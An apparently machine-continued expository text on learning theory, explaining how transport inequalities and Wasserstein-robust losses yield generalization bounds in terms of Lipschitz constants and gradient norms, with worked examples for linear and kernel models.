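When a model fits noisy labels, the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant also grows with the sample size. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) considers inputs from a unit ball and labels between $-1$ and 1, with $\sigma^2$ the average variance of the label given the input. No model has a true squared error below $\sigma^2$, so a model with training error $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ has a gap of at least $\varepsilon$. The paper proves that, with high probability, every such model has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\varepsilon n^{1/d}$, whatever its architecture or number of weights. For these models, $Ln^{-1/d}$ therefore stays at least of order $\varepsilon$ however large $n$ is. The requirement is mild in high dimension because $n^{1/d}$ is close to 1. For example, it is 1.004 when $d=3{,}072$ and $n=50{,}000$.

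## Why a small gradient keeps one function's sample average near its true mean

The slow rate $n^{-1/d}$ in the last section came from functions that depend on the sample. For a bounded loss $f$ fixed before drawing the sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. But this bound uses only the range of the loss, so two losses with the same range get the same bound even if one is nearly flat at most data points. Gao replaces the range with the Lipschitz constant or the root-mean-square gradient norm. This requires the data distribution to satisfy a transport inequality.

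### Transport inequalities

The relative entropy of a distribution $Q$ with respect to $P$ is the average log ratio of their densities, $H(Q|P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\log(dQ/dP)$. It is zero when $Q=P$ and infinite when $Q$ puts mass where $P$ has none. By Sanov's theorem, the probability that $n$ independent draws from $P$ look like draws from $Q$ is roughly $e^{-nH(Q|P)}$.

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ of the last section averages the distance that mass travels. The version of order 2, $W_2$, uses the root-mean-square distance instead. For $p=1$ or $2$, a distribution $P$ satisfies the transport inequality $T_p(\tau)$ if

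$$W_p(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,H(Q|P)}\qquad\text{for every } Q.$$

A sample from such a $P$ is unlikely to resemble any distribution far from $P$. Since an average never exceeds the corresponding root mean square, $W_1\le W_2$, so $T_2(\tau)$ implies $T_1(\tau)$.

The standard Gaussian satisfies $T_2(2)$. Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, give Talagrand's proof for one dimension. Let $X$ be standard Gaussian, and let $T$ be the increasing function for which $T(X)$ has distribution $Q$. By the change-of-variables formula, the log density ratio at $T(X)$ is $\tfrac12(T(X)^2-X^2)-\log T'(X)$. Taking expectations and integrating by parts gives

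$$H(Q|P)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,(T(X)-X)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[T'(X)-1-\log T'(X)\big].$$

The first term is at least $\tfrac12W_2(Q,P)^2$. The second expectation is never negative, because $b-1\ge\log b$ for every positive $b$. In higher dimensions we can apply the inequality one coordinate at a time and add the results, so the constant stays at 2. The constant cannot be smaller, because shifting the mean by a vector $m$ gives $W_2=\|m\|$ and $H=\|m\|^2/2$.

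$T_1$ is a much weaker condition. Djellout, Guillin and Wu proved that it holds for some $\tau$ exactly when $\mathbb{E}\exp(a\|z\|^2)$ is finite for some $a>0$, so it requires only that the tails be at least as thin as a Gaussian's. For data in a set of diameter $D$, Pinsker's inequality gives a constant. At most a fraction $\sqrt{H/2}$ of the mass has to move, and none of it moves further than $D$, so $T_1(D^2/2)$ holds. Gao gives a constant four times as large, $2D^2$.

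| Data distribution | Constant in $T_1$ | Constant in $T_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with identity covariance, any dimension | 2 | 2 |
| Density $e^{-V}$, with the second derivative of $V$ at least $\kappa>0$ in every direction | $2/\kappa$ | $2/\kappa$ |
| Any distribution on a set of diameter $D$ | $D^2/2$ | may not exist |
| Two or more separate clusters in a set of diameter $D$ | $D^2/2$ | does not exist |

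The function from the first section that is 0 on one interval and 1 on another shows why $T_2$ fails for separate clusters. If each interval holds half of the population, its sample average is the fraction of the sample in the second interval, which has standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The gradient is zero at every data point, so the gradient norm cannot bound this error. The Lipschitz constant is 10, which gives a valid bound with $T_1$.

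More generally, $T_2(\tau)$ implies the Poincaré inequality

$$\operatorname{Var} f\le\frac{\tau}{2}\,G(f)^2,$$

where $G(f)$ is the root-mean-square gradient norm. A function that takes a different constant value on each cluster violates it. For distributions on a bounded set, Gozlan, Malamut and Waldspurger (2026), in *Functional inequalities along Wasserstein geodesics*, point out that $T_2$ holds with some constant exactly when a Poincaré inequality does. Clusters that overlap need not be a problem. Gao mentions mixtures whose components each satisfy a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, a condition that implies $T_2$, and are not too far apart in chi-squared divergence.

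The constant $\tau$ can depend on the dimension. A formula that Gao takes from Bolley and Villani gives $\tau=\frac2a\big(1+\log\mathbb{E}\exp(a\|z\|^2)\big)$ for $T_1$. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least $2\,\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2$ for every $a$. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives at least 6,144, whereas Talagrand's argument gives 2. Since the bounds below grow like $\sqrt\tau$, the formula makes them at least 55 times larger than Talagrand's value does.

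### The Wasserstein-robust loss

The Wasserstein-robust loss of $f$ is its worst expected value over all distributions within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of a given distribution $P$. We need the amount by which it exceeds the ordinary expected loss,

$$\mathcal{E}_p(\rho;f)=\sup_{W_p(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Qf-\mathbb{E}_Pf .$$

Robust training uses the sample distribution $P_n$ in place of $P$. Two lemmas of Gao show that this excess is essentially a Lipschitz penalty for order 1 and a gradient penalty for order 2.

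For order 1, $\mathcal{E}_1(\rho;f)\le\rho\,L(f)$, because the mass travels $\rho$ on average and the loss rises by at most $L(f)$ per unit of distance. Equality holds if the loss keeps rising at the rate $L(f)$ arbitrarily far out. We can then move a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mass by about $\rho/\varepsilon$, and the increase in expected loss approaches $\rho L(f)$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The logistic loss of a linear model behaves like this, so with a weight norm of 5 the excess is exactly $5\rho$.

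Other losses may have a smaller excess. A bounded loss cannot rise by more than its range, however large $\rho$ is. Gao also considers the newsvendor problem, where a shop pays $h$ per unit of unsold stock and $b$ per unit of unmet demand. For this loss the excess is at least $\min(h,b)/\max(h,b)$ times $\rho L(f)$.

For order 2, suppose that the gradient of $f$ is itself Lipschitz, with smoothness constant $\beta$. Then

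$$\big|\mathcal{E}_2(\rho;f)-\rho\,G(f)\big|\le\beta\rho^2 .$$

Gao proves this through a dual optimisation problem, but we can also argue directly. Suppose a transport plan moves a random point $X$ by a vector $V$ whose root-mean-square length is at most $\rho$. By smoothness,

$$f(X+V)\le f(X)+\|\nabla f(X)\|_*\,\|V\|+\tfrac12\beta\|V\|^2 .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected loss rises by at most $\rho\,G(f)+\tfrac12\beta\rho^2$. For a lower bound, we move each point along its direction of steepest increase by the distance $\rho\,\|\nabla f(X)\|_*/G(f)$. The root-mean-square distance is then $\rho$, and the expected loss rises by at least $\rho\,G(f)-\tfrac12\beta\rho^2$. This argument works only if every point has room to move, and its remainder is half of Gao's.

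The penalties differ because order 2 gives long moves more weight than order 1 does. Under order 1, moving 1% of the data by 100 units is as large a shift as moving all of it by one unit, so the worst shift can move a small fraction of the data to where the loss is steepest. Under order 2, the first shift is ten times as large as the second, so the worst shift moves every point slightly, and further where the gradient is larger. For the logistic model of the first section, with one badly classified point in a hundred, the Lipschitz constant was 5 and the root-mean-square gradient norm was 0.50. A radius of 0.01 therefore gives an excess of 0.05 under order 1 and about 0.005 under order 2.

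### The concentration inequality

Suppose that $P$ satisfies $T_p(\tau)$ and that $f(z)$ grows no faster than $\|z\|^p$. Gao proves that, for any $t>0$, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

$$\mathbb{E}f-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nf(z_i)\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_p\Big(\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}};\,-f\Big).$$

The minus sign appears because the gap is positive when the sample average is below the true mean, so the bound depends on how far a shift can lower the loss. The sign changes neither the Lipschitz constant nor the gradient norm.

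Gao's proof applies the transport inequality to all $n$ examples jointly, which also covers more complicated functions of the sample. For the average of a single function, a shorter argument gives the same result. Fix $\lambda>0$, and let $Q$ be the distribution whose density relative to $P$ is proportional to $e^{-\lambda f}$, which gives more weight to examples with low loss. By the definition of relative entropy,

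$$\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(\mathbb{E}f-f(z))}=\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}f-\mathbb{E}_Qf)-H(Q|P).$$

Write $h$ for $H(Q|P)$. The transport inequality places $Q$ within distance $\sqrt{\tau h}$ of $P$, so $\mathbb{E}f-\mathbb{E}_Qf$ is at most $r(h)=\mathcal{E}_p(\sqrt{\tau h};-f)$. Since the examples are independent, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(\text{gap}>\varepsilon)\le\exp\Big(n\,\sup_{h\ge0}\big[\lambda r(h)-h\big]-n\lambda\varepsilon\Big).$$

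The function $r$ is concave, because mixing two shifted distributions also mixes their transport plans. We can therefore choose $\lambda$ so that the supremum is attained at $h=t/n$. With $\varepsilon=r(t/n)$, the terms containing $\lambda$ cancel and the right-hand side is $e^{-t}$.

Inserting the two lemmas gives the corollary that the rest of the theory builds on. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

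$$\text{generalization gap}\;\le\;\begin{cases}\sqrt{\dfrac{\tau t}{n}}\;L(f) & \text{if } P \text{ satisfies } T_1(\tau),\\[2ex] \sqrt{\dfrac{\tau t}{n}}\;G(f)+\dfrac{\beta\tau t}{n} & \text{if } P \text{ satisfies } T_2(\tau).\end{cases}$$

The first line requires $f$ to be Lipschitz, and the second requires its gradient to be Lipschitz. $G(f)$ is an expectation over the true distribution, not an average over the sample. On a set of diameter $D$ we can take $\tau=D^2/2$, and the first line becomes $L(f)\,D\sqrt{t/(2n)}$. This is the bound from Hoeffding's inequality for a loss with range $L(f)\,D$.

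The assumptions are close to necessary. Gozlan and Léonard show that if the first line holds for every Lipschitz function and all $n$ and $t$, then $P$ satisfies $T_1(\tau)$. The second line implies the Poincaré inequality above, because for large $n$ the gap is approximately Gaussian with variance $\operatorname{Var}f/n$, and the probability that it exceeds the bound is below $e^{-t}$ for every $t$ only if $\operatorname{Var}f\le\frac\tau2G(f)^2$.

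The Poincaré inequality also connects the gradient bound to older variance bounds. Bernstein's inequality has the leading term $\sqrt{2t\operatorname{Var}f/n}$, and replacing the variance with its Poincaré bound turns this into $\sqrt{\tau t/n}\;G(f)$. So for a single fixed function, the gradient bound's leading term is no better than the variance bound's. The advantage of the gradient bound is its link to the robust loss and hence to gradient penalties.

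In high dimension, the radius $\sqrt{\tau t/n}$ is much smaller than the Wasserstein ball around the sample needs to contain the true distribution. Esfahani and Kuhn had earlier chosen a radius large enough to contain it, which requires order $n^{-1/d}$. For 10,000 draws from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the true distribution is more than 70 units from the sample distribution, while the concentration inequality with $t=3$ uses a radius of 0.024. For a fixed logistic loss, the order-1 excess is $\rho L(f)$ around any distribution, so with probability 95% the robust loss of the sample at this radius is at least the true risk.

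### A worked example

Suppose the inputs in each class are Gaussian with identity covariance, with mean $\mu$ for class $+1$ and $-\mu$ for class $-1$. The logistic loss of a linear classifier with weights $w$ and no bias is $\log(1+e^{-w\cdot z})$, where $z=yx$ is the label times the input. In both classes $z$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and identity covariance, so its distribution satisfies $T_2(2)$ even if the classes are far apart.

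Let the weight norm be 5 and let $w\cdot z$ have mean 8.1, so the classifier gets about 5% of examples wrong. Then $L(f)=5$, and the root-mean-square slope of the loss in $w\cdot z$ is about 0.2, so $G(f)=5\times0.2=1$. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most $\tfrac14$, so $\beta=25/4=6.25$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $t=3$, the factor $\sqrt{\tau t/n}$ is 0.0245, and each bound fails with probability at most 5%.

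| | Leading term | Remainder term | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1, Lipschitz constant | 0.122 | none | 0.12 |
| Order 2, gradient norm | 0.0245 | 0.0038 | 0.028 |

The loss has a standard deviation of about 0.65, so by the central limit theorem the actual gap exceeds 0.011 with probability 5%. The gradient bound is about 2.6 times this value, and the Lipschitz bound is about 11 times it. With these values of $L(f)$, $G(f)$ and $\beta$, the gradient bound is smaller than the Lipschitz bound when there are at least 15 examples.

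### Labels

The example absorbs the label into $z$, but in general the loss depends on the input and the label separately. For linear prediction, Gao sets the transport cost of changing a label to infinity, so only the gradient with respect to the input matters, and assumes a transport inequality for the inputs alone.

This assumption is too weak for regression. Suppose the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the input, and the model always predicts 0. Its absolute error then equals the label. The input gradient is zero everywhere and the Lipschitz constant in the input is also zero, which would make the bound zero. But the average of 100 labels has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the gap is often positive.

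The corollary doesn't apply here because the pair $(x,y)$ satisfies no transport inequality when labels cannot change. A distribution with 60% ones is at infinite transport distance from one with 50%, although the relative entropy is only 0.020. Even without label noise, when the input determines the label, the share of each class varies from sample to sample. Gao and colleagues justify fixed labels by pointing to image tasks such as ImageNet, where the labels are correct. That is a good reason not to guard against wrong labels, but how often each label occurs is still subject to sampling error.

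One remedy is to let labels move, with $|y-y'|$ as the distance between them. The absolute error of a linear model then has the Lipschitz constant $\max(\|w\|_*,1)$ from the first section, and the loss of the constant prediction has Lipschitz constant 1 instead of 0. That loss depends only on the label, for which $T_1(1/2)$ holds, so the bound for 100 examples and $t=3$ is 0.12. In training, shrinking the weights no longer lowers the penalty once $\|w\|_*$ is below 1. For class labels, this remedy works only with order 1, because examples with different labels form separate clusters and $T_2$ fails.

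Another remedy is to treat the two sources of error separately. Let $m(y)$ be the expected loss of examples with label $y$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}f-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nf(x_i,y_i)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(m(y_i)-f(x_i,y_i)\big)+\Big(\mathbb{E}\,m(y)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nm(y_i)\Big).$$

The inputs are still independent once we fix the labels, so if the inputs of each class satisfy $T_1(\tau)$, the first sum is at most $\sqrt{\tau t/n}$ times the Lipschitz constant in the input alone. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the last bracket by $\sqrt{t/(2n)}$ times the largest difference in expected loss between two classes. Both bounds hold together with probability at least $1-2e^{-t}$. The label term vanishes when the expected loss is the same in every class. A similar split works for order 2, where each class needs its own $T_2$ inequality, so different classes can lie in separate clusters.

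## From one function to a whole class of models

The bound of the last section applies to a loss that we fix before drawing the sample. In training, we choose the loss after drawing the sample, and the bound can fail badly. Suppose the inputs come from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the functions are $f_w(x)=w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|=1$. Each function has Lipschitz constant 1 and true mean 0, so for any fixed $w$, with $n=10{,}000$ and $t=3$, the gap exceeds 0.0245 with probability at most 5%. A learner that minimises the sample average chooses the $w$ that points directly away from the mean of the training inputs. That mean has length about $\sqrt{3072/10000}=0.55$, so the chosen function has a gap of about 0.55 on practically every sample, which is 23 times the bound.

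For a finite class of $N$ losses, we can add up the failure probabilities, which amounts to replacing $t$ with $t+\log N$. Gao extends this to infinite classes either by covering the set of parameters with a fine grid or by adapting Rademacher complexity so that flat functions get a smaller bound than steep ones.

### Covering the parameters at scale 1/n

Let $f_\theta$ be the loss of the model with parameters $\theta$, and suppose that nearby parameters give nearby losses:

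$$|f_{\theta'}(z)-f_\theta(z)|\le\kappa(z)\,\|\theta'-\theta\| .$$

The factor $\kappa(z)$ is the sensitivity of the loss to the weights, and it may depend on the example. For a linear model whose loss has Lipschitz constant $K$ in the prediction, $\kappa(z) = K\|x\|$.

It helps to rewrite the single-function inequality. The Wasserstein excess of $-f$ is the expected loss minus the lowest expected loss within distance $\rho$ of the population $P$, so the inequality is equivalent to

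$$\inf_{W_p(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q f\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(z_i).$$

The proof then takes three steps.

1. Choose a cover of the parameter set at scale $1/n$. Let $N$ be the number of its centres.
2. Apply the inequality to the loss at each centre, with $t+\log N$ in place of $t$. It holds at all centres together with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$.
3. Move from the nearest centre to an arbitrary $\theta$, a distance of at most $1/n$. The left side changes by at most $1/n$ times the largest expected value of $\kappa$ within distance $\rho$ of $P$, and the right side by at most $1/n$ times the sample average of $\kappa$.

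With the radius

$$\rho_n=\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,(t+\log N)}{n}},$$

every $\theta$ therefore satisfies

$$\text{generalization gap}\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_p(\rho_n;-f_\theta)+\frac1n\Big(\sup_{W_p(Q,P)\le\rho_n}\mathbb{E}_Q\kappa+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\kappa(z_i)\Big).$$

The last term, the discretisation error, is $2\kappa/n$ if $\kappa$ is constant. Otherwise, Gao bounds the sample average of $\kappa$ by its mean plus one standard deviation. By Chebyshev's inequality, this bound fails with probability at most $1/n$.

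The excess is at most $\rho_nL(f_\theta)$ for order 1 and at most $\rho_nG(f_\theta)+\beta\rho_n^2$ for order 2. Both bounds use the variation of the trained model, not of the nearest centre. We get this only because step 3 compares expected losses before introducing the Lipschitz constant, since a small change in $\theta$ can affect the Lipschitz constant much more than the loss. For example, the functions $\theta\sin(1000x)$ have $\kappa=1$, so moving $\theta$ by $1/10{,}000$ changes the loss by at most 0.0001 but changes the Lipschitz constant by 0.1.

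The number of parameters $d$ enters through $N$. Suppose that all parameters lie in a ball of radius $B$, and choose as many points in it as possible with distances above $\varepsilon$. These points form a cover at scale $\varepsilon$, because otherwise we could add another. The balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around them are disjoint and fit into a ball of radius $B+\varepsilon/2$. Comparing volumes gives $N\le(1+2B/\varepsilon)^d$, so at scale $1/n$

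$$\log N\le d\log(1+2Bn),$$

and the radius is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ up to a logarithm. With $\tau=2$, $t=3$, $B=5$ and $n=10{,}000$, ten parameters give a radius of 0.154, compared with 0.0245 for a single function.

The scale $1/n$ is fine enough for the discretisation error to be included in the remainder. A coarser cover at scale $1/\sqrt n$ would reduce the radius only to 0.120, and its discretisation error would be of order $1/\sqrt n$, the same order as the leading term.

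Chaining over parameter covers removes the logarithm. In *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions*, Bianchini, Halm and colleagues (2021) use Dudley's integral to bound the gap by $44\,\kappa B\sqrt{d/n}$ plus a confidence term. The leading term is now multiplied by $\kappa$, the loss's sensitivity to the weights. They recommend this bound for models with fewer parameters than examples. They study robots that make and break contact with the ground, where this sensitivity can be large. In their example of a falling mass, the predicted velocity changes by 200 per unit change in the model's one parameter, the height of the ground. For a loss with $\kappa=200$, one parameter and $B=1$, the leading term is 88 at 10,000 examples, while the discretisation error at scale $1/n$ is 0.04. The leading term in Gao's bound depends instead on the sensitivity to the input,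 which is also large for the falling mass.

In *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* (2021), An and Gao extend the covering proof to losses with kinks and to dependent examples, such as successive states of a Markov chain. Their proof requires a transport inequality for the joint distribution of the sample. Their sensitivity $\kappa$ is constant, which avoids the extra failure probability of $1/n$. They print the remainder for order 1 as $2/n$, which is its value for $\kappa=1$.

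### Replacing the true gradient norm with the sample's

A learner can use the Lipschitz constant directly as a penalty. But the gradient norm $G(f)$ depends on the unknown population, so the learner has only its sample version $G_n(f)$.

Gao controls the ratio of the two through

$$\sigma=\sup_\theta\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f_\theta\|_*^4}}{\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f_\theta\|_*^2},$$

which is large if a few examples contribute most of the mean square. For a single function and $n>8\sigma^2t$,

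$$G(f)\le G_n(f)\Big(1+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2t}{n}}\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$. Only this direction matters, because the danger is a sample that makes the model look flatter than it is. For the first section's loss with one steep point in 10,000, $\sigma=100$, and with $t=3$ the condition requires 240,000 examples.

The same cover extends this bound to the whole class, again adding the logarithm of the covering number to $t$. The losses must still be close, but now their input gradients must also vary smoothly with the parameters, which adds another term of order $1/n$ to the remainder.

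### Localising by variation instead of variance

A cover of the parameters always brings in their number, even if the class is much simpler than the number suggests. Rademacher complexity can avoid this. If no function in a class $F$ has a Lipschitz constant above $\gamma$, then the largest gap in the class changes by at most $\gamma/n$ for each unit that one example moves. With $T_1(\tau)$ in place of McDiarmid's inequality, the symmetrisation argument gives, for every $f$ in $F$ at once,

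$$\text{generalization gap}\;\le\;\gamma\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}+2\,\mathbb{E}\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(F).$$

For every function in the class, this bound uses the term for the steepest function and the complexity of the whole class, so a flat model doesn't get a smaller bound.

Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, faced a similar problem. Learning algorithms tend to pick functions with small error, but the complexity of the full class also counts functions that they would never pick, and error bounds based on it cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The authors therefore consider only functions with small variance. If a class takes values in an interval of width $b$ and no function in it has variance above $r$, one case of their theorem bounds every gap by

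$$4\,\mathbb{E}\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)+\sqrt{\frac{2rt}{n}}+\frac{4bt}{3n}.$$

Both leading terms are smaller for a subclass with small variance.

Gao measures the size of a function by its variation, $T(f)=L(f)^2$ for order 1 and $T(f)=G(f)^2$ for order 2. Under $T_2(\tau)$, the Poincaré inequality of the last section implies that functions with $G(f)^2\le r$ have variance at most $\tau r/2$. The localised Rademacher complexity at level $r$ is the expected Rademacher complexity of the set

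$$\{cf:\ f\in F,\ 0\le c\le1,\ T(cf)\le r\}.$$

The multiplier $c$ adds shrunken copies of steep functions to the set, which prevents the complexity from growing faster than $\sqrt r$. Without these copies, the complexity could jump as $r$ grows and new functions enter. Since $T$ is quadratic, multiplying every function at level $r_2$ by $\sqrt{r_1/r_2}$, where $r_1<r_2$, gives functions that all belong to level $r_1$. The complexity at $r_1$ is therefore at least $\sqrt{r_1/r_2}$ times that at $r_2$.

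A function $\psi$ with this property is called sub-root. More precisely, $\psi(r)$ is non-negative and non-decreasing, and $\psi(r)/\sqrt r$ is non-increasing. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) uses the same definition and quotes the lemma that local complexities of star-shaped classes are sub-root. A class is star-shaped if it contains all shrunken copies of its functions.

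A sub-root function $\psi$ that is not zero everywhere has exactly one positive fixed point $r_*$, where $\psi(r_*)=r_*$. The ratio $\psi(r)/r$ falls from infinity to zero as $r$ grows, so it equals 1 exactly once. For example, $\psi(r)=\sqrt{ar/n}$ has the fixed point $r_*=a/n$. A complexity of order $1/\sqrt n$ at a fixed $r$ therefore has a fixed point of order $1/n$.

A constant loss has zero variation whatever its value. For example, the logistic loss of a linear model with zero weights is $\log2$ everywhere. Its scaled-down copies $c\log2$ therefore belong to every level, and their Rademacher complexity is about $0.28/\sqrt n$, so the fixed point could not be of order $1/n$. To avoid this, we subtract $\log2$ from all the losses, which does not change any gap or gradient.

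### Slicing the class into levels

The next step replaces the largest Lipschitz constant in the class, $\gamma$, with the individual function's constant, $L(f)$, up to a factor of two. We divide the class into slices with Lipschitz constants between $\gamma/2$ and $\gamma$, between $\gamma/4$ and $\gamma/2$, and so on. Within each slice, the largest constant is at most twice that of any member, so applying the class bound to each slice separately replaces $\gamma$ with $2L(f)$.

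After about $\log_2(\gamma\sqrt{\tau tn})$ halvings, the Lipschitz constants contribute less than $1/n$, so we can put all the remaining functions into one last slice. The total failure probability is $e^{-t}$ times the number of slices, and that number grows only logarithmically with $n$. With $\gamma=5$, $\tau=2$ and $n=10{,}000$, twelve slices are enough, and raising $t$ from 3 to 5.5 keeps the total failure probability below 5%.

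The complexity of the whole class remains, and Gao removes it by shrinking steep functions. Let $r_0$ be the largest solution of $2\sqrt{r\,r_*}+1/n=r$, which satisfies $r_0\le4r_*+2/n$. Gao multiplies each $f$ with $L(f)>\sqrt{r_0}$ by $\sqrt{r_0}/L(f)$. The resulting functions all belong to level $r_0$, and by the sub-root property their complexity is at most $\sqrt{r_0r_*}$. So the complexity term and the $1/n$ from the last slice add up to at most $r_0$.

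For a function that we did not shrink, $r_0$ is part of the remainder. For one that we did, undoing the shrinking multiplies the whole inequality by $L(f)/\sqrt{r_0}$ and turns $r_0$ into $\sqrt{r_0}\,L(f)$. Adding the two cases gives Gao's theorem for Lipschitz regularisation. With high probability, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\text{generalization gap}\;\le\;\Big(2\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}+\sqrt{4r_*+\frac2n}\Big)L(f)+4r_*+\frac2n .$$

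If $r_*$ is of order $1/n$, the coefficient of $L(f)$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the remainder of order $1/n$.

For many classes the bound on the localised complexity is exactly proportional to $\sqrt r$, and slicing is then enough on its own. The complexity of a slice is at most $2\sqrt{r_*}\,L(f)$ for every $f$ in it, so with a few more slices

$$\text{generalization gap}\;\le\;\Big(2\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}+4\sqrt{r_*}\Big)L(f)+\frac1n .$$

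This removes $4r_*$ from the remainder and roughly doubles the contribution of the complexity to the leading term.

### Linear models

Consider a linear classifier whose weights $w$ satisfy $\|w\|_2\le B$ and whose loss is $\ell(w\cdot z)$, where $z=yx$ is the label times the input and $\ell$ has Lipschitz constant $K$. Suppose that $z$ satisfies $T_1(\tau)$, and let $M^2=\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2$.

For weights of norm at most $R$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

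$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|w\|\le R}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,w\cdot z_i\;\le\;\frac Rn\,\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_iz_i\Big\|\;\le\;\frac{RM}{\sqrt n}.$$

The last step holds because the signs are independent, so the cross terms in the squared length average to zero. The Lipschitz constant of $w\cdot z$ is $\|w\|$, so the localised complexity is at most $M\sqrt{r/n}$ and the fixed point is $M^2/n$. Slicing by $\|w\|$ and applying the contraction lemma within each slice, we obtain for all weights at once

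$$\text{generalization gap}\;\le\;\frac{2K}{\sqrt n}\big(\sqrt{\tau t}+2M\big)\|w\|+\frac1n .$$

The number of weights does not appear.

Gao starts from the assumption that $C=\log\mathbb{E}\exp(a\|x\|^2)$ is finite for some $a>0$. The formula of Bolley and Villani then gives $\tau=2(1+C)/a$, and Jensen's inequality gives $M^2\le C/a$. The result has the same form, with the coefficient

$$2\Big(K\sqrt{\frac{2(1+C)t}{an}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_n}\Big),\qquad \varepsilon_n=\frac{4K^2C}{an}+\frac{2K}n,$$

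and the remainder $\varepsilon_n$. Gao's proof shrinks the losses of different models by different factors before applying the contraction lemma, which covers only a single loss function. Slicing first avoids this problem.

The example also covers regression, where the result fails at $w=0$ because of the label sampling error described in the last section. In classification, $w=0$ gives every example the same loss.

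To compare the two repairs, suppose the inputs lie in the unit ball, so $\tau=2$ and $M\le1$. With $K=1$, $B=5$, $n=10{,}000$ and failure probabilities of about 5%, the coefficients of $\|w\|$ are as follows.

| Number of weights | Covering the parameters | Slicing with Rademacher complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 0.107 |
| 3,072 | 2.66 | 0.107 |

The covering bound is tighter for models with up to four weights. For 3,072 weights and $\|w\|=5$, it bounds the gap by 13.3, while the other bound is 0.53. The logistic loss varies by only 5 on the unit ball, so the covering bound is useless in this case.

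The bound is "dimension-free" in that it depends on the length of the inputs, not their number of coordinates. If the length grows with the dimension, so does the bound. For standard Gaussian inputs in 3,072 dimensions, $M$ is 55 and the coefficient rises to 2.3, close to the 2.66 from the covering argument. No method could remove the dimension in that case, because the example at the start of this section has a gap of $\sqrt{d/n}$.

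Uniform bounds also show how well the trained model does compared with its best competitor. Let $\rho$ be the coefficient and $\varepsilon$ the remainder in a bound that holds for the whole class, and let $\hat f$ minimise the empirical risk plus $\rho L(f)$. For any fixed $f$ in the class, the penalised empirical risk of $\hat f$ is no larger than that of $f$. The single-function bound, applied to $-f$, controls how far the sample average of $f$ lies above its mean. Together these give

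$$\mathbb{E}\hat f\;\le\;\mathbb{E}f+\Big(\rho+\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}\Big)L(f)+\varepsilon .$$

If training finds the global minimum of the penalised risk, the trained model has nearly as low a true risk as any model with a moderate Lipschitz constant in the class.

### Kernel models

Linear models are convenient because their Lipschitz constant is the norm of their weights. In general, a small Lipschitz constant does not imply small weights, so Gao adds an assumption to connect the two.

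A kernel model is a weighted sum of similarities to reference points, $f(x)=\sum_j\theta_jk(x,x_j)$. Its natural size is the kernel norm $\|f\|_k$, whose square is $\sum_{i,j}\theta_i\theta_jk(x_i,x_j)$. Gao assumes that, for some $\zeta>0$, every $f$ satisfies

$$G(f)^2\ge\zeta\|f\|_k^2 .$$

Since $G(f)\le L(f)$, every function with $L(f)^2\le r$ then has kernel norm at most $\sqrt{r/\zeta}$. A standard bound on the complexity of kernel classes gives $\psi(r)=2s\sqrt{r/(\zeta n)}$, where $s^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x)$. The fixed point of $\psi$ is $r_*=4s^2/(\zeta n)$.

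This formula depends on the input dimension and the number of reference points through $\zeta$. For the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2)$ with $d$-dimensional inputs, the mean squared gradient $G(f)^2$ is a quadratic form in $f$ whose trace is at most $d$. If the reference points give $J$ linearly independent functions, the trace is also at least $\zeta J$, so $\zeta\le d/J$. Since $s=1$ for this kernel, the fixed point is at least $4J/(dn)$. With infinitely many independent functions, no positive $\zeta$ exists, so the theorem does not apply. A penalty on the kernel norm itself does not require a positive $\zeta$, because the complexity bound is already proportional to that norm.

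### The theorem for gradient norms

For order 2, the proof uses the same slices and shrinking, with $G(f)$ in place of $L(f)$. One step is harder because the worst shift now moves the training examples along the gradients at those examples, so the proof needs the mean squared gradient over the sample for all functions at once.

Gao therefore introduces a second class, made up of the normalised squared gradients $\|\nabla f(z)\|_*^2/G(f)^2$. Let $A_n$ be its expected Rademacher complexity. It is large if the class can place a steep stretch on top of any training examples we choose. For gradients with smoothness constant $\beta$ and data satisfying $T_2(\tau)$, the theorem states that with high probability every $f$ in the class satisfies

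$$\text{generalization gap}\;\le\;\Big(2\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}\,(1+A_n)+\sqrt{4r_*+2\varepsilon_n}\Big)G(f)+4r_*+2\varepsilon_n,$$

$$\varepsilon_n=\frac{\beta\tau t+1+A_n}{n}.$$

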